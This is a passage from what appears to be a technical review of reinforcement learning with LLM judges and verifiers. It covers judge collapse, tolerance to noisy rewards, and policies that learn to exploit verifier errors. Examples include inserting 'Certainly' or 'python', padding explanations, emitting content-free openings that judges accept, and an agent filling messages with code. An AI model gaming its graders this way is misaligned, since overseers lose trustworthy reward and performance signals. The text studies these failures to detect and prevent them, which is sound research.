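| Labeled examples, strong penalty, 3 votes | 74.77% |
| Labeled examples, weaker penalty, 3 votes | 75.56% |
| Labeled and replayed examples, 3 votes | 76.27% |
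| Labeled and replayed examples, 8 votes | 77.02% |

Each improvement is less than a percentage point, which amounts to a handful of prompts. The runs also lasted only 100 steps, while the 55.1% figure comes from step 400, so they show that self-grading can help for a while but don't rule out a later collapse.

Two of the stabilizers carry risks of their own. One is the penalty, which can punish correct verdicts. If a prompt asks for three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", and the response uses the word but gets everything else right, the penalty discourages the model's correct yes votes on the bullet points and on Paris. Too much of this would make the grader reject good work, which may be why the weaker penalty did better.

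Replayed examples have the opposite weakness. If the model has become lenient, six of its eight votes may approve a bad item, and training then teaches it that the item passes. Only the labeled examples correct this independently, so the method still needs some outside labels.

### Middle scores and empty answers

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, also train one model to write and grade, but on coding problems, where tests reveal which solutions are correct. The model sees two of its own solutions and scores each from 1 to 10, which the researchers convert to a scale from 0 to 1. The truth is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and each score earns

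1 − |score − truth| if the distance is at most 0.2, and otherwise 0

Singh and colleagues then average the two rewards. They report that without the 0.2 cutoff, the verifier learns to give every solution a safe middle score such as 0.5, and training becomes unstable.

The formula does not quite support their explanation that the verifier is avoiding the risk of being very wrong. Without the cutoff, a score of 0.5 always earns 0.5. If 0 and 1 are equally likely to be correct, guessing either one also earns 0.5 on average, and if one is 60% likely, choosing it earns 0.6 on average. A middle score would be the best choice under squared error, but under this reward it is never better than choosing the likelier of 0 and 1. Something else in the training process probably contributes.

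The cutoff removes any reward for a middle score, but as in the earlier example, it can favor whichever verdict is more common.

In the second failure, the model begins to write empty solutions. This can happen if the verifier trains on pairs of wrong solutions, because empty solutions are easy to recognize as wrong and earn the full grading reward. The correctness reward does not discourage them on problems the model never solves, since a serious attempt also earns nothing for correctness.

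Singh and colleagues therefore train the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct solution. If every solution is empty, no pair qualifies, so the model earns no grading reward. The model could still produce one correct solution and one empty one, but the correctness reward then favors the correct solution over the empty one.

This pairing rule favors high scores. If half the pairs have one correct solution and half have two, 75% of the solutions are correct, and a verifier that always gives the top score gets an average reward of 0.75. Training only on pairs with one correct solution would reduce this to 0.5, so a verifier with any ability to tell the two solutions apart would do better than one that always gives the top score.

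The trained verifier does not seem to have collapsed this way. When choosing among 16 solutions to each problem in LiveCodeBench-v5, a coding benchmark, it picked a correct one 53.9% of the time, compared with 47.4% for a model trained to score solutions one at a time. A verifier that gave everything the top score could not have chosen so well. But because it never trained on a pair of wrong solutions, it may have learned to expect that at least one is right. That expectation does no harm in picking the best solution, but it could in deciding whether any solution is good enough to use.

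### Unbalanced training labels

A verifier can also learn to reject everything. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained one on math solutions of which about 75% were wrong, and it quickly moved towards calling every solution false. Rejecting everything gets an average reward of about 0.75 per solution, compared with 0.7 for a verifier that judges each solution and is right 70% of the time. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions stopped the collapse. With that mix, the average reward for always rejecting drops to 0.5, below the 0.7 that the 70%-accurate verifier still gets.

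*CoVerRL* (2026), a method that trains a solver and verifier together, includes a theoretical argument for the same remedy. With one correct and one wrong answer to each question, the verifier's average reward is

½ + ½ × [P(accept the correct answer) − P(accept the wrong answer)]

The verifier's reward does not change if it becomes more lenient or more strict towards both answers by the same amount. It can increase its reward only by treating them differently, so balanced training works much like training on preferences between the two.

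A verifier trained on a balanced set of correct and wrong answers can still accept more wrong answers than correct ones in use. Suppose it accepts 70% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, and only 25 of every 100 answers it grades are correct. For every 100 answers, it then accepts 17.5 correct ones and 22.5 wrong ones. A developer needs to set the acceptance threshold using the mix of correct and wrong answers that the verifier will grade in use.

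Yang and colleagues handle abstention with a threshold too. Their verifier writes 16 critiques of each solution, and the system abstains if the verifier accepts the solutions with the chosen answer in fewer than 20% of their critiques, on average. They score each question +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Their smaller solver, answering every question once, averaged −0.016, slightly worse than if it had always abstained. Majority voting raised this to 0.114, and the verifier with its threshold raised it to 0.327. The verifier could not learn to abstain on everything, because "abstain" was not a verdict it could give in training.

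### Consistency rewards and the missing tie

A developer might try to prevent contradictions by rewarding a judge for consistent verdicts, but a judge that calls every comparison a tie would then earn the maximum reward.

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing the judge's verdicts with reference scores instead. A pairwise verdict earns a reward of 2 if it matches the order of the two reference scores, or declares a tie when they are equal, and 0 otherwise. Only 3.9% of the sampled data are ties, so a judge that always declared a tie would average about 0.08, while one that always chose the first answer would average 0.94.

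When the judge scores a single answer, part of its reward is 2 minus the distance between its score and the reference score, with a minimum of zero. The judge can still earn much of this by always giving a middle score. If the reference scores are 7, 8 and 9 equally often, always answering 8 earns an average of 1.33 out of 2.

The trained judge's single scores agreed with its pairwise verdicts 65.5% of the time, up from 60.6% for the model it started from. Without the consistency stage, agreement with the reference verdicts fell from 71.5% to 68.9% on the researchers' own benchmark. Recall, the share of a verdict's cases that the judge gets right, fell much further when averaged over the three verdicts, from 66.9% to 57.4%. So the stage probably helped most with the rarest verdict, which is likely the tie.

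A simpler way to discourage order bias is to train on every pair in both orders. *MENLO* (2025), a study of judges for 47 languages, does this. A judge that always picks the first answer is then right on exactly half of the pairs with a winner, whatever the original balance of labels.

There is much less evidence that training produces always-tie judges than that it produces always-yes judges. The incentive to tie is clear from the arithmetic, but the clearest cases of judges that tie on nearly everything come from strict prompts. One reason there is less evidence is that many developers remove the tie option. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, note that a judge's verdicts can include "tie" or "unclear", but they drop tied examples and train a judge that must choose A or B. The pairwise judge in *Examining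 Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) must also choose one of two responses.

A two-way judge cannot collapse into ties, but it must pick a winner even when two answers are equally good, and order bias may determine its choice. As with abstention, a developer can add ties after training by using the minimum gap described earlier.

### Checks while the judge trains

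Accuracy can rise while a judge collapses, so a developer should also track how often it gives each verdict to good answers and to bad ones. Consider four verifiers grading a set in which 25% of the answers are good:

| Verifier | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Verdict entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0% | 0% | 75% | 50% | 0 bits |
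| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 bits |
| Lenient | 95% | 60% | 54% | 68% | 0.90 bits |
| Equally good on both | 70% | 30% | 70% | 70% | 0.97 bits |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of good answers a verifier accepts and the share of bad answers it rejects. A verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 50%, whatever the mix of good and bad answers. When most answers are bad, plain accuracy can give the highest rank to a verifier that rejects everything.

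Verdict entropy measures how varied the verdicts are. If the verifier accepts a share a of all answers, the entropy is

−a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

Measuring how much a verifier's verdicts vary across answers needs no labels, so a developer can do it at every training step. This variation falls to zero in a full collapse, but a developer cannot use it to distinguish a good verifier from random guessing. Calling the verifier repeatedly on the same answer can help, because random verdicts vary as much on one answer as across different answers. Hong and colleagues note that reinforcement learning on final verdicts tends to make a model's output less varied in general. Verdicts on the same answer therefore normally become more consistent, but a drop in variation across a fixed mix of answers is a warning sign.

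The acceptance rate should rise as the policy improves, so only the labels can reveal whether the verifier is becoming lenient, by showing that it accepts a growing share of bad answers. For a model that grades itself, the labeled sample should include its latest responses, since a verifier can stay accurate on old examples while missing the model's current mistakes. For scores, the developer can compare the averages for good and bad answers, which move closer together in a middle-score collapse. If the judge can declare ties, the table needs a third column, and recall should be averaged over all three verdicts.

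A verdict that has become rare during training can recover. In Bottman and Oblomkov's code experiments, "buggy" verdicts on buggy programs fell almost to zero at a moderate reward but were rising again when training ended. The developer can check whether the rare verdict still appears in the judge's sampled outputs. If it doesn't, GRPO has no examples of it to reinforce, and it is safer to return to an earlier checkpoint and change the reward or the balance of labels.

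## Which verifier errors a policy learns to exploit

Even a verifier that has not collapsed makes errors. How much these errors harm a policy depends largely on whether the policy can exploit them.

### When errors are random

Suppose a verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, and chance alone decides which. A correct answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one earns 0.3. In general,

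expected reward = false positive rate + J × true correctness

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

where true correctness is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here J is 0.6. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the 0.3 that every answer receives regardless of quality and leaves only the gap of 0.6 between correct and wrong answers. The signal therefore shrinks in proportion to J. Gupta and Joshi note that this is exact if the algorithm only subtracts the mean, and that dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor.

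Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this model to predict how training proceeds. If J is positive, correct answers get higher advantages on average and the policy improves, but more slowly than with a perfect verifier. When J is 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps. If J is zero, the rewards carry no information about correctness, and if J is negative, training makes the policy worse.

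This was tested on Python problems with Qwen2.5-3B, which solved 12.8% of them before training. Each program was run against its tests, and the results were then flipped at random. The table shows averages over five runs of 1,410 steps.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
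| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The policy improved clearly when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero and collapsed when it was negative. The noisy runs also ended lower than the clean one, and the experiment was too short to show whether they would have caught up. The theory suggests that catching up would take a long time. With a perfect verifier, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of training time, but with any false negatives it falls only in inverse proportion to training time. Reducing the remaining errors to a hundredth would take 100 times as long with false negatives, compared with ten times as long without them. If the developer also penalizes the policy for moving away from the original model, the noisy run may never catch up, because accuracy settles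 at a level that depends on J.

The strict verifier trained a better policy than the lenient one, although both have a J of 0.3. Of 100 answers from the untrained model, about 13 are correct. The strict verifier accepts four of those and no wrong answers, while the lenient one accepts all 13 and 61 wrong answers. Rad and colleagues link the difference in policies to how fast errors shrink late in training, but that part of their theory favors the lenient verifier because it has no false negatives.

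### How much random error a policy tolerates

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for every answer to a random 40% of maths questions. This makes J 0.2, but Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.85% with accurate rewards. When they reversed the rewards for 50% of questions, which makes J zero, training failed.

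A policy can still learn when every reward is reversed in some groups. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, point out that reversing a group's rewards changes the sign of every advantage in GRPO but not its size. If a share p of groups is reversed, the average training signal is 1 − 2p times the clean one, so it still points in the right direction whenever p is below 50%. When they trained Qwen3 8B to write code, reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the validation score by less than one point from the 89.0% reached with clean rewards, and reversing 30% lowered it by two points. These estimates are rough, and the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

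Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 30% of questions, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. They attribute this to the model's weak reasoning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found that tolerance depends on how good a model already is at the task. With random rewards, Llama-3.1-8B improved on two sets of logic tasks but not on maths, where Qwen2.5-7B held up reasonably well. J doesn't account for this difference between policies because it describes only the verifier.

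The Qwen result is also weaker evidence for noisy verifiers than it first appears. Lv and colleagues trained the same model with a reward for using phrases such as "First, I need to", without checking any answers. Its accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell as it kept rethinking its answers until it ran out of space. So most of the rise from 5% required no information about correctness. Memorized test problems may have helped too. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes similar gains by a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mainly to MATH-500 problems in its training data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, that model needed correct rewards to improve reliably.

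The pattern of random errors matters as well as the rate. With 10% of rewards flipped, Plesner and colleagues' policy reached a best score of 89.1% when they reversed the rewards for whole groups and 86.4% when they reversed them for single answers, compared with 90.0% for clean training. One likely reason is that reversing all eight rewards in a group of correct answers leaves them equal and causes no update, while reversing only one gives that correct answer an advantage of −2.65. Lv and colleagues had argued instead that flips of single answers would hardly matter. Plesner and colleagues ran most of these comparisons only once or twice, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

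Learned judges' errors are not random. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass them, the policy's best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one. The smaller judge may have been less accurate, or its errors may have been more harmful, but one run with each judge is not enough to tell which.

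### Errors tied to a feature of the answer

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random verifier errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is correct. A systematic error depends on something else about the question or answer, such as a keyword, a format or a length. Random error rates stay constant during training, but systematic error rates change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid the errors.

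Suppose a verifier's only flaw is that it accepts any answer containing a certain phrase, and 5% of wrong answers contain it. J is then 0.95, close to its maximum of 1. If the policy learns to use the phrase in every answer, the verifier accepts every wrong answer and J falls to zero.

GRPO can spread such a phrase quickly. Consider eight answers to one prompt, of which two are correct and a third is wrong but contains the phrase. The verifier accepts three, so the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. All three accepted answers get the same advantage:

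(1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = 1.29

Without the exploit, the two correct answers would have had an advantage of 1.73 each.

Now suppose the policy cannot solve the prompt, so the exploit is the only accepted answer in the group of eight. Its advantage is then 2.65, about twice what it was in the first group, so training reinforces the exploit more strongly when there are no correct answers to reinforce. The difference is smaller in Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, where the exploit's advantage is 0.625 in the first group and 0.875 in the second.

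A random false positive on an unsolvable prompt also gets 2.65. But random errors reward a different kind of answer each time, so their effects on the policy largely cancel out, while the exploit's effects add up because they all favor the same phrase.

Systematic false negatives are usually less dangerous, because the policy can avoid them and still solve the problem. If a verifier rejects correct answers in one format, the policy gets more reward by giving correct answers in a format the verifier accepts.

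### Planting errors in a perfect checker

Egashira and colleagues tested these ideas on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They planted one error at a time in the checker and trained two models for 500 steps, with four answers per question. The table shows accuracy on 500 new questions, measured with the exact checker.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
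|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common maths format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

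Qwen lost at most 3.4 points to random errors. OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker randomly rejected half its correct answers, so random errors can do harm in a run of fixed length. The two keywords did far more damage, and their effects were very different.

The policy learned to put "Certainly" at the start of answers that otherwise contained normal arithmetic. Once nearly every answer included the word, nearly every answer passed, and the policy could gain little more reward by becoming more accurate. Egashira and colleagues call this a plateau. With "python", the policy inserted the word but also wrote Python-like code and made up the output. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, it gave −33.0534. Training reinforced all of this behavior, and accuracy collapsed.

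Accepting near misses also produced a plateau. By about step 50, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer because the policy had learned to give answers close to the right one. The researchers then halved the accepted range, accepting near misses only above the right answer or only below it. The narrower checker made fewer errors at the start but trained a worse policy, especially with OLMo, probably because it rewarded consistent over- or underestimation.

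The policies could work around even extreme false negatives. One checker rejected every answer in English, and at first nearly all answers were in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words that confused the language detector. Accuracy then rose in both cases, after a delay.

A systematic false positive does little harm if the policy cannot trigger it reliably. When the checker accepted any answer within a certain length range, the policy usually failed to hit that range consistently. The false positive rate mostly stayed below 30%, and the errors only delayed training. Wider ranges were easier to hit and did more harm, as did ranges near the length of a normal answer.

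Which errors get exploited also depends on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw that destroyed the other two models had no effect on it. It did worse than the others with "Certainly".

### What makes a trigger harmful

Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage to explain why some triggers cause a plateau and others a collapse. It is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from the exact checker. In a group of four answers, two of them correct, the correct ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If a trigger appears in both correct answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or 0.33. A positive value means the trigger tends to appear in correct answers.

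They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four examples show the pattern:

| Trigger | Share of answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

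Phrases that accompany correct work spread however common they are at the start, and accuracy plateaus. Phrases that accompany wrong answers cause a collapse if they are common at the start. One example is "Reason step by", which comes from the prompt. The policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. If such a phrase is rare at the start, correct answers without it can spread first, and the phrase dies out.

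Gupta and Joshi summarize this rule as the conditional advantage times the initial frequency. Both factors matter, but a larger product does not always mean more harm. "To the result" has the largest product of the four in absolute terms (0.033, compared with 0.017 for "reason step by"), yet it did much less damage. It is safer to use the sign of the advantage to predict the type of failure, and the frequency to predict whether a trigger with a negative advantage will spread at all. "Rare" is relative here, since every phrase in the experiment appeared in 5 to 15% of answers at the start.

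A trigger must also work reliably for a policy to learn to exploit it. When "python" earned a reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about step 100. When the trigger worked half the time, the policy did not exploit it, and training was close to normal.

Competition from correct answers is a likelier explanation for this than the one Gupta and Joshi give, which is that the conditional advantage was too low. The exact checker determines that advantage, so it does not depend on how often the trigger works. Early on, when the policy is right about 20% of the time, a trigger that works half the time earns more reward than trying to solve the problem. Once accuracy passes 50%, solving the problem earns more. If the trigger has not become dominant by then, the policy begins to use it less.

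Using the exact checker on one step in ten helped similarly, turning most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Seven degraded verifiers

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies errors that are less artificial than planted keywords. It degrades an exact verifier in seven ways that resemble the shortcuts developers take. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features determined each decision.

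The exact reward combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (the share of necessary features that the explanation cites). Suppose three features determine a decision and the policy's explanation cites eight, including those three. The explanation has a recall of 1 but a precision of 3/8, for a combined score of 0.55. A verifier that checks only whether the cited features are sufficient gives the same explanation the maximum score.

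The researchers trained the policy for 150 steps against each verifier while the exact verifier scored every output. Before training, they measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. The policy's true score started at 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs.

| What the verifier rewarded | Selection error | Final true score |
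|---|---|---|
| The exact reasons | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficient features, with no penalty for extras | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| The right decision, whatever the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| The exact reasons, with 5% of features misread | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| The exact reasons, with 15% of features misread | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| The exact reasons, with 30% of features misread | 0.308 | 0.641 |
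| Reasons by category, with related features merged | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Reasons under outdated rules, with one rule missing | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Reasons as read by a language model | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The policy exploited two of the seven verifiers, sufficiency and recall-only, by padding its explanations with irrelevant features. In one sufficiency run, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6. In the other, the verifier's score on held-out requests reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. Word counts did not rise, so a length check would have missed the padding.

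The verifier that rewarded only the right decision failed for a different reason. Nearly every answer contained the right decision, so rewards were uniform in 137 of the 150 steps and the policy learned nothing from those steps. The verifiers with merged categories or outdated rules and the language-model judge did little or no harm, because they still ranked explanations in nearly the right order.

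Random misreading at a rate of 15% or more did about as much damage as the padding and left the policy worse than before training, although it was not an exploit. The rate applies to each of ten features, so at 15% about 80% of explanations contained at least one misreading. It is therefore not directly comparable to the error rates that Plesner and colleagues found tolerable, which count a different unit.

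### How well the audit predicted the damage

Selection error alone did not predict the damage. The decision-only verifier had by far the highest error but did less harm than the two that the policy exploited. Arunkumar and colleagues needed two more pieces of information. One was whether the verifier scores explanations too high or too low on average, which they could also measure in advance. The other was the share of training steps in which the rewards differ, which requires a short pilot run. They fitted this formula:

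loss of true score ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with differing rewards

β was 1.81 for verifiers that score too high and 0.77 for those that score too low. With a selection error of 0.2 and differing rewards on 60% of steps, the formula predicts a loss of 0.22 for a generous verifier and 0.09 for a harsh one. Generous errors cost more because they can reward a bad habit that the policy is able to learn, while harsh errors mostly waste signal.

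The formula fits the first set of runs well, but the researchers fitted it after seeing their results. The replication, which used different software and a second model family, is a better test. The policy again padded its explanations under the sufficiency verifier, and all ten runs ended below the control, seven of them by more than two standard errors. But the losses were between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs, and the fitted values of β were only a quarter to a third as large. The audit therefore predicted the kind of failure much better than its size.

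The audit found that the language-model judge mostly ranked explanations correctly, and the policy trained with it did as well as the controls, though this was a single run with a single judge. The researchers had informally expected the policy to exploit the judge, because it scored the untrained policy's explanations at 0.884 when their true score was 0.731.

A more capable policy can be more vulnerable to verifier errors. In the replication, Phi-3.5-mini's true score fell by only 0.017 under the sufficiency verifier when it started at 0.672. After more preparatory training raised the starting score to 0.764, it fell by 0.087.

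A combined score can also hide an exploit when the task changes. Arunkumar and colleagues tested the padding policy on real access rules it had not seen in training. The policy still cited nearly every feature, but on these rules it had the highest combined score of all the policies, 0.779, because its very high recall outweighed its poor precision.

### From planted errors to real verifiers

These experiments isolate cause and effect, but at a small scale. Arunkumar and colleagues trained no model larger than 4 billion parameters. Egashira and colleagues saw the same pattern when they repeated their main experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, but they trained it for only 250 steps. Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 used a Qwen model, so there is little evidence on other model families.

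Most planted triggers also work every time and are planted alone, while a real verifier may have several flaws that interact. Egashira and colleagues tested one such combination, a verifier that accepted any answer containing "Certainly" but rejected all answers in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped producing the English trigger and learned the task after a delay. OLMo, trained with the same verifier, collapsed completely.

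## Training runs in which the policy found the verifier's errors

A verifier with fixed weights can still become less accurate during training because the policy's answers change. Error rates measured on the untrained policy's answers may not hold for the answers the policy writes a few hundred steps later.

### Drift

A verifier can catch fewer wrong answers when a stronger model writes them. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions without a reference answer. On maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger solver. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites these figures. Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious slips, whereas strong models tend to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently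 from it.

This experiment compares different models, not one policy at different stages of training. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has measured the effect directly in reinforcement learning. The verifier also had no reference answer. A verifier that only has to compare a final answer with the correct one should be harder to mislead with a well-argued wrong solution.

This kind of drift is easy to miss because the verifier's overall accuracy can rise while it happens. Suppose the weaker model solves 40 problems in 100 and the verifier accepts 90% of its correct solutions, while the stronger model solves 80 and the verifier accepts all 80. With the catch rates above, J (one minus the sum of the two error rates) falls from 0.58 to 0.17, so the training signal shrinks by more than two thirds. But the share of correct verdicts rises from 77% to 83%, because the stronger model produces fewer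 wrong answers for the verifier to miss.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a similar result from a small test of two newer judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro. The judges were given programs that had all passed a weak set of tests, though some were wrong. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model had written the programs, DeepSeek ranked a correct one above a wrong one 89% of the time and MiMo did so 79% of the time. When each judged programs it had written itself, the figures were 62% and 64%, where guessing would give 50%. Each did about as badly on the other's programs, so the drop can be explained without a bias towards its own work. The small model's programs also differed from the judges' programs in other ways, so the test is weak evidence about the effect of generator strength alone.

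Rule-based verifiers err in the opposite direction. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that three common maths checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected more correct ones as the models improved. Stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers can take many equivalent forms. On one difficult dataset, the simplest checker rejected 22% of a strong model's correct answers.

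In one training run in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the judge that supplied the reward was the policy's own majority vote. The share of correct rewards fell gradually from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps, while the proxy reward kept rising. That judge changed along with the policy, but in most of the cases below the verifier stayed fixed, and training moved the policy towards answers that the verifier wrongly accepted.

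### Openings with no answer after them

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started from a failed training run. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received each question, the policy's response and the reference answer, and output yes or no. During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words), and the policy diverged abruptly from the initial model. It had stopped solving problems and was writing only the kind of phrase that introduces a solution, and the judge accepted these responses.

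Gupta and Joshi report that 94.26% of the outputs became one such phrase. None of these phrases contains an answer, so true accuracy was at most about 6%, regardless of the proxy reward.

Zhao and colleagues then tried ten content-free responses on a range of judges, using questions from five test sets. Some of the responses were only a space or a punctuation mark, and the rest were short introductory phrases. The table gives the average share of these responses that each judge accepted, and the highest share for any one response on any one test set. The last column gives each judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

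| Judge | Accepted, average | Accepted, worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 160,000 judgments | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| The same, with 20,000 truncated answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people nearly as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted two thirds of the responses with no content. The agreement test could not reveal this because it included only genuine attempts to answer the questions.

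Using a larger judge did not help either. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models were easier to fool than the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, which combined good agreement with fairly low acceptance of empty responses. Removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school maths, so perhaps a capable judge solves the problem itself and accepts the response because its own result matches the reference answer, without checking what the policy wrote. On broader reasoning questions, though, removing the question only lowered the rate from 62.3% to 50.1%, and many of those answers cannot be judged without the question.

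Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts was an unreliable defence. It lowered the average for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9% but raised the average for Qwen2.5-7B to 40.4%.

To repair the failure, Zhao and colleagues trained a judge on examples of it. They took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 judgments, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which typically restates the problem or describes what the solution will do. They labelled all of these sentences as wrong, added them to the original data and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the result. None of the added sentences matched any of the ten test responses, so the judge's improvement extended to openings it had not seen.

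The last three rows of the table show how much the truncated answers contributed. Training on the original judgments had already cut the average from 12.6% to 1.1%, although a change of prompt may explain part of that. The truncated answers made the most difference in the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. The worst case matters more for training, since a policy needs only one response that fools the judge. Agreement with people barely changed, so the judge had not simply become stricter about everything. Gupta and Joshi point out that these tests were all offline and no policy trained against the repaired judge, so the evidence is still incomplete.

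### Ten runs, five collapses

A single training run is weak evidence of how often a policy will find an exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that repeated GRPO training on maths problems with ten random seeds and a judge that answered yes or no. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs, which became locked in within about 170 steps. Empty outputs made up 88% of the false positives.

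Groups with uniform rewards produce no update, so nothing pushes the policy back once all its outputs are empty and accepted.

With five collapses in ten runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. If it is 50%, a developer who trains once has a one in two chance of seeing nothing wrong, and three runs would all look healthy one time in eight. The runs also varied widely in severity, with a mean of 655 false positives and a median of 168, so a few runs account for most of the total.

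Fine-tuning the judge on content that had fooled it cut the average to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. Other triggers still fooled the fine-tuned judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time, so the fine-tuning blocked the exploits this policy tended to find but did not remove the underlying weakness.

### An agent that overwhelmed its judge

The same problem arises when the policy is an agent that acts through software. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on a simulated smartphone, with apps for email, messages, calendars and shopping. The verifier compares every action that changes something with a reference list. It checks that details such as an email's identifier match exactly, and uses an LLM judge for free text.

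In search tasks, the agent looks up information and sends the user the answer in a single message. That message is the only action on the reference list, so the reward depends heavily on the LLM judge. When Froger and colleagues trained an agent with this reward, it learned to fill the message with increasingly complex code. In their example, the judge accepted a message that opens as if to report a result and continues with nested conditional logic that never produces one.

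In later experiments, adding a second check on the style of the message, worded the same for every task, stopped the exploit. Froger and colleagues describe the episode briefly and give no training curves, so readers can't tell how quickly the exploit arose or how much real ability the agent lost.

In a test on 450 hand-labelled attempts, 99% of those the finished verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53% for an LLM judge given all the criteria in one prompt. The attempts came from various models running the benchmark, so the 99% measures accuracy on ordinary behaviour rather than resistance to a policy in training.

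### Verifiers that reason and verifiers that only decide

Huang and colleagues compared several learned verifiers in otherwise similar training runs. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B. A rule-based checker graded each maths answer first, and a learned verifier then graded every answer the rules rejected, including all nonsense. An answer passed if either verifier accepted it, so this arrangement recovers correct answers in unusual formats but cannot reduce false positives.

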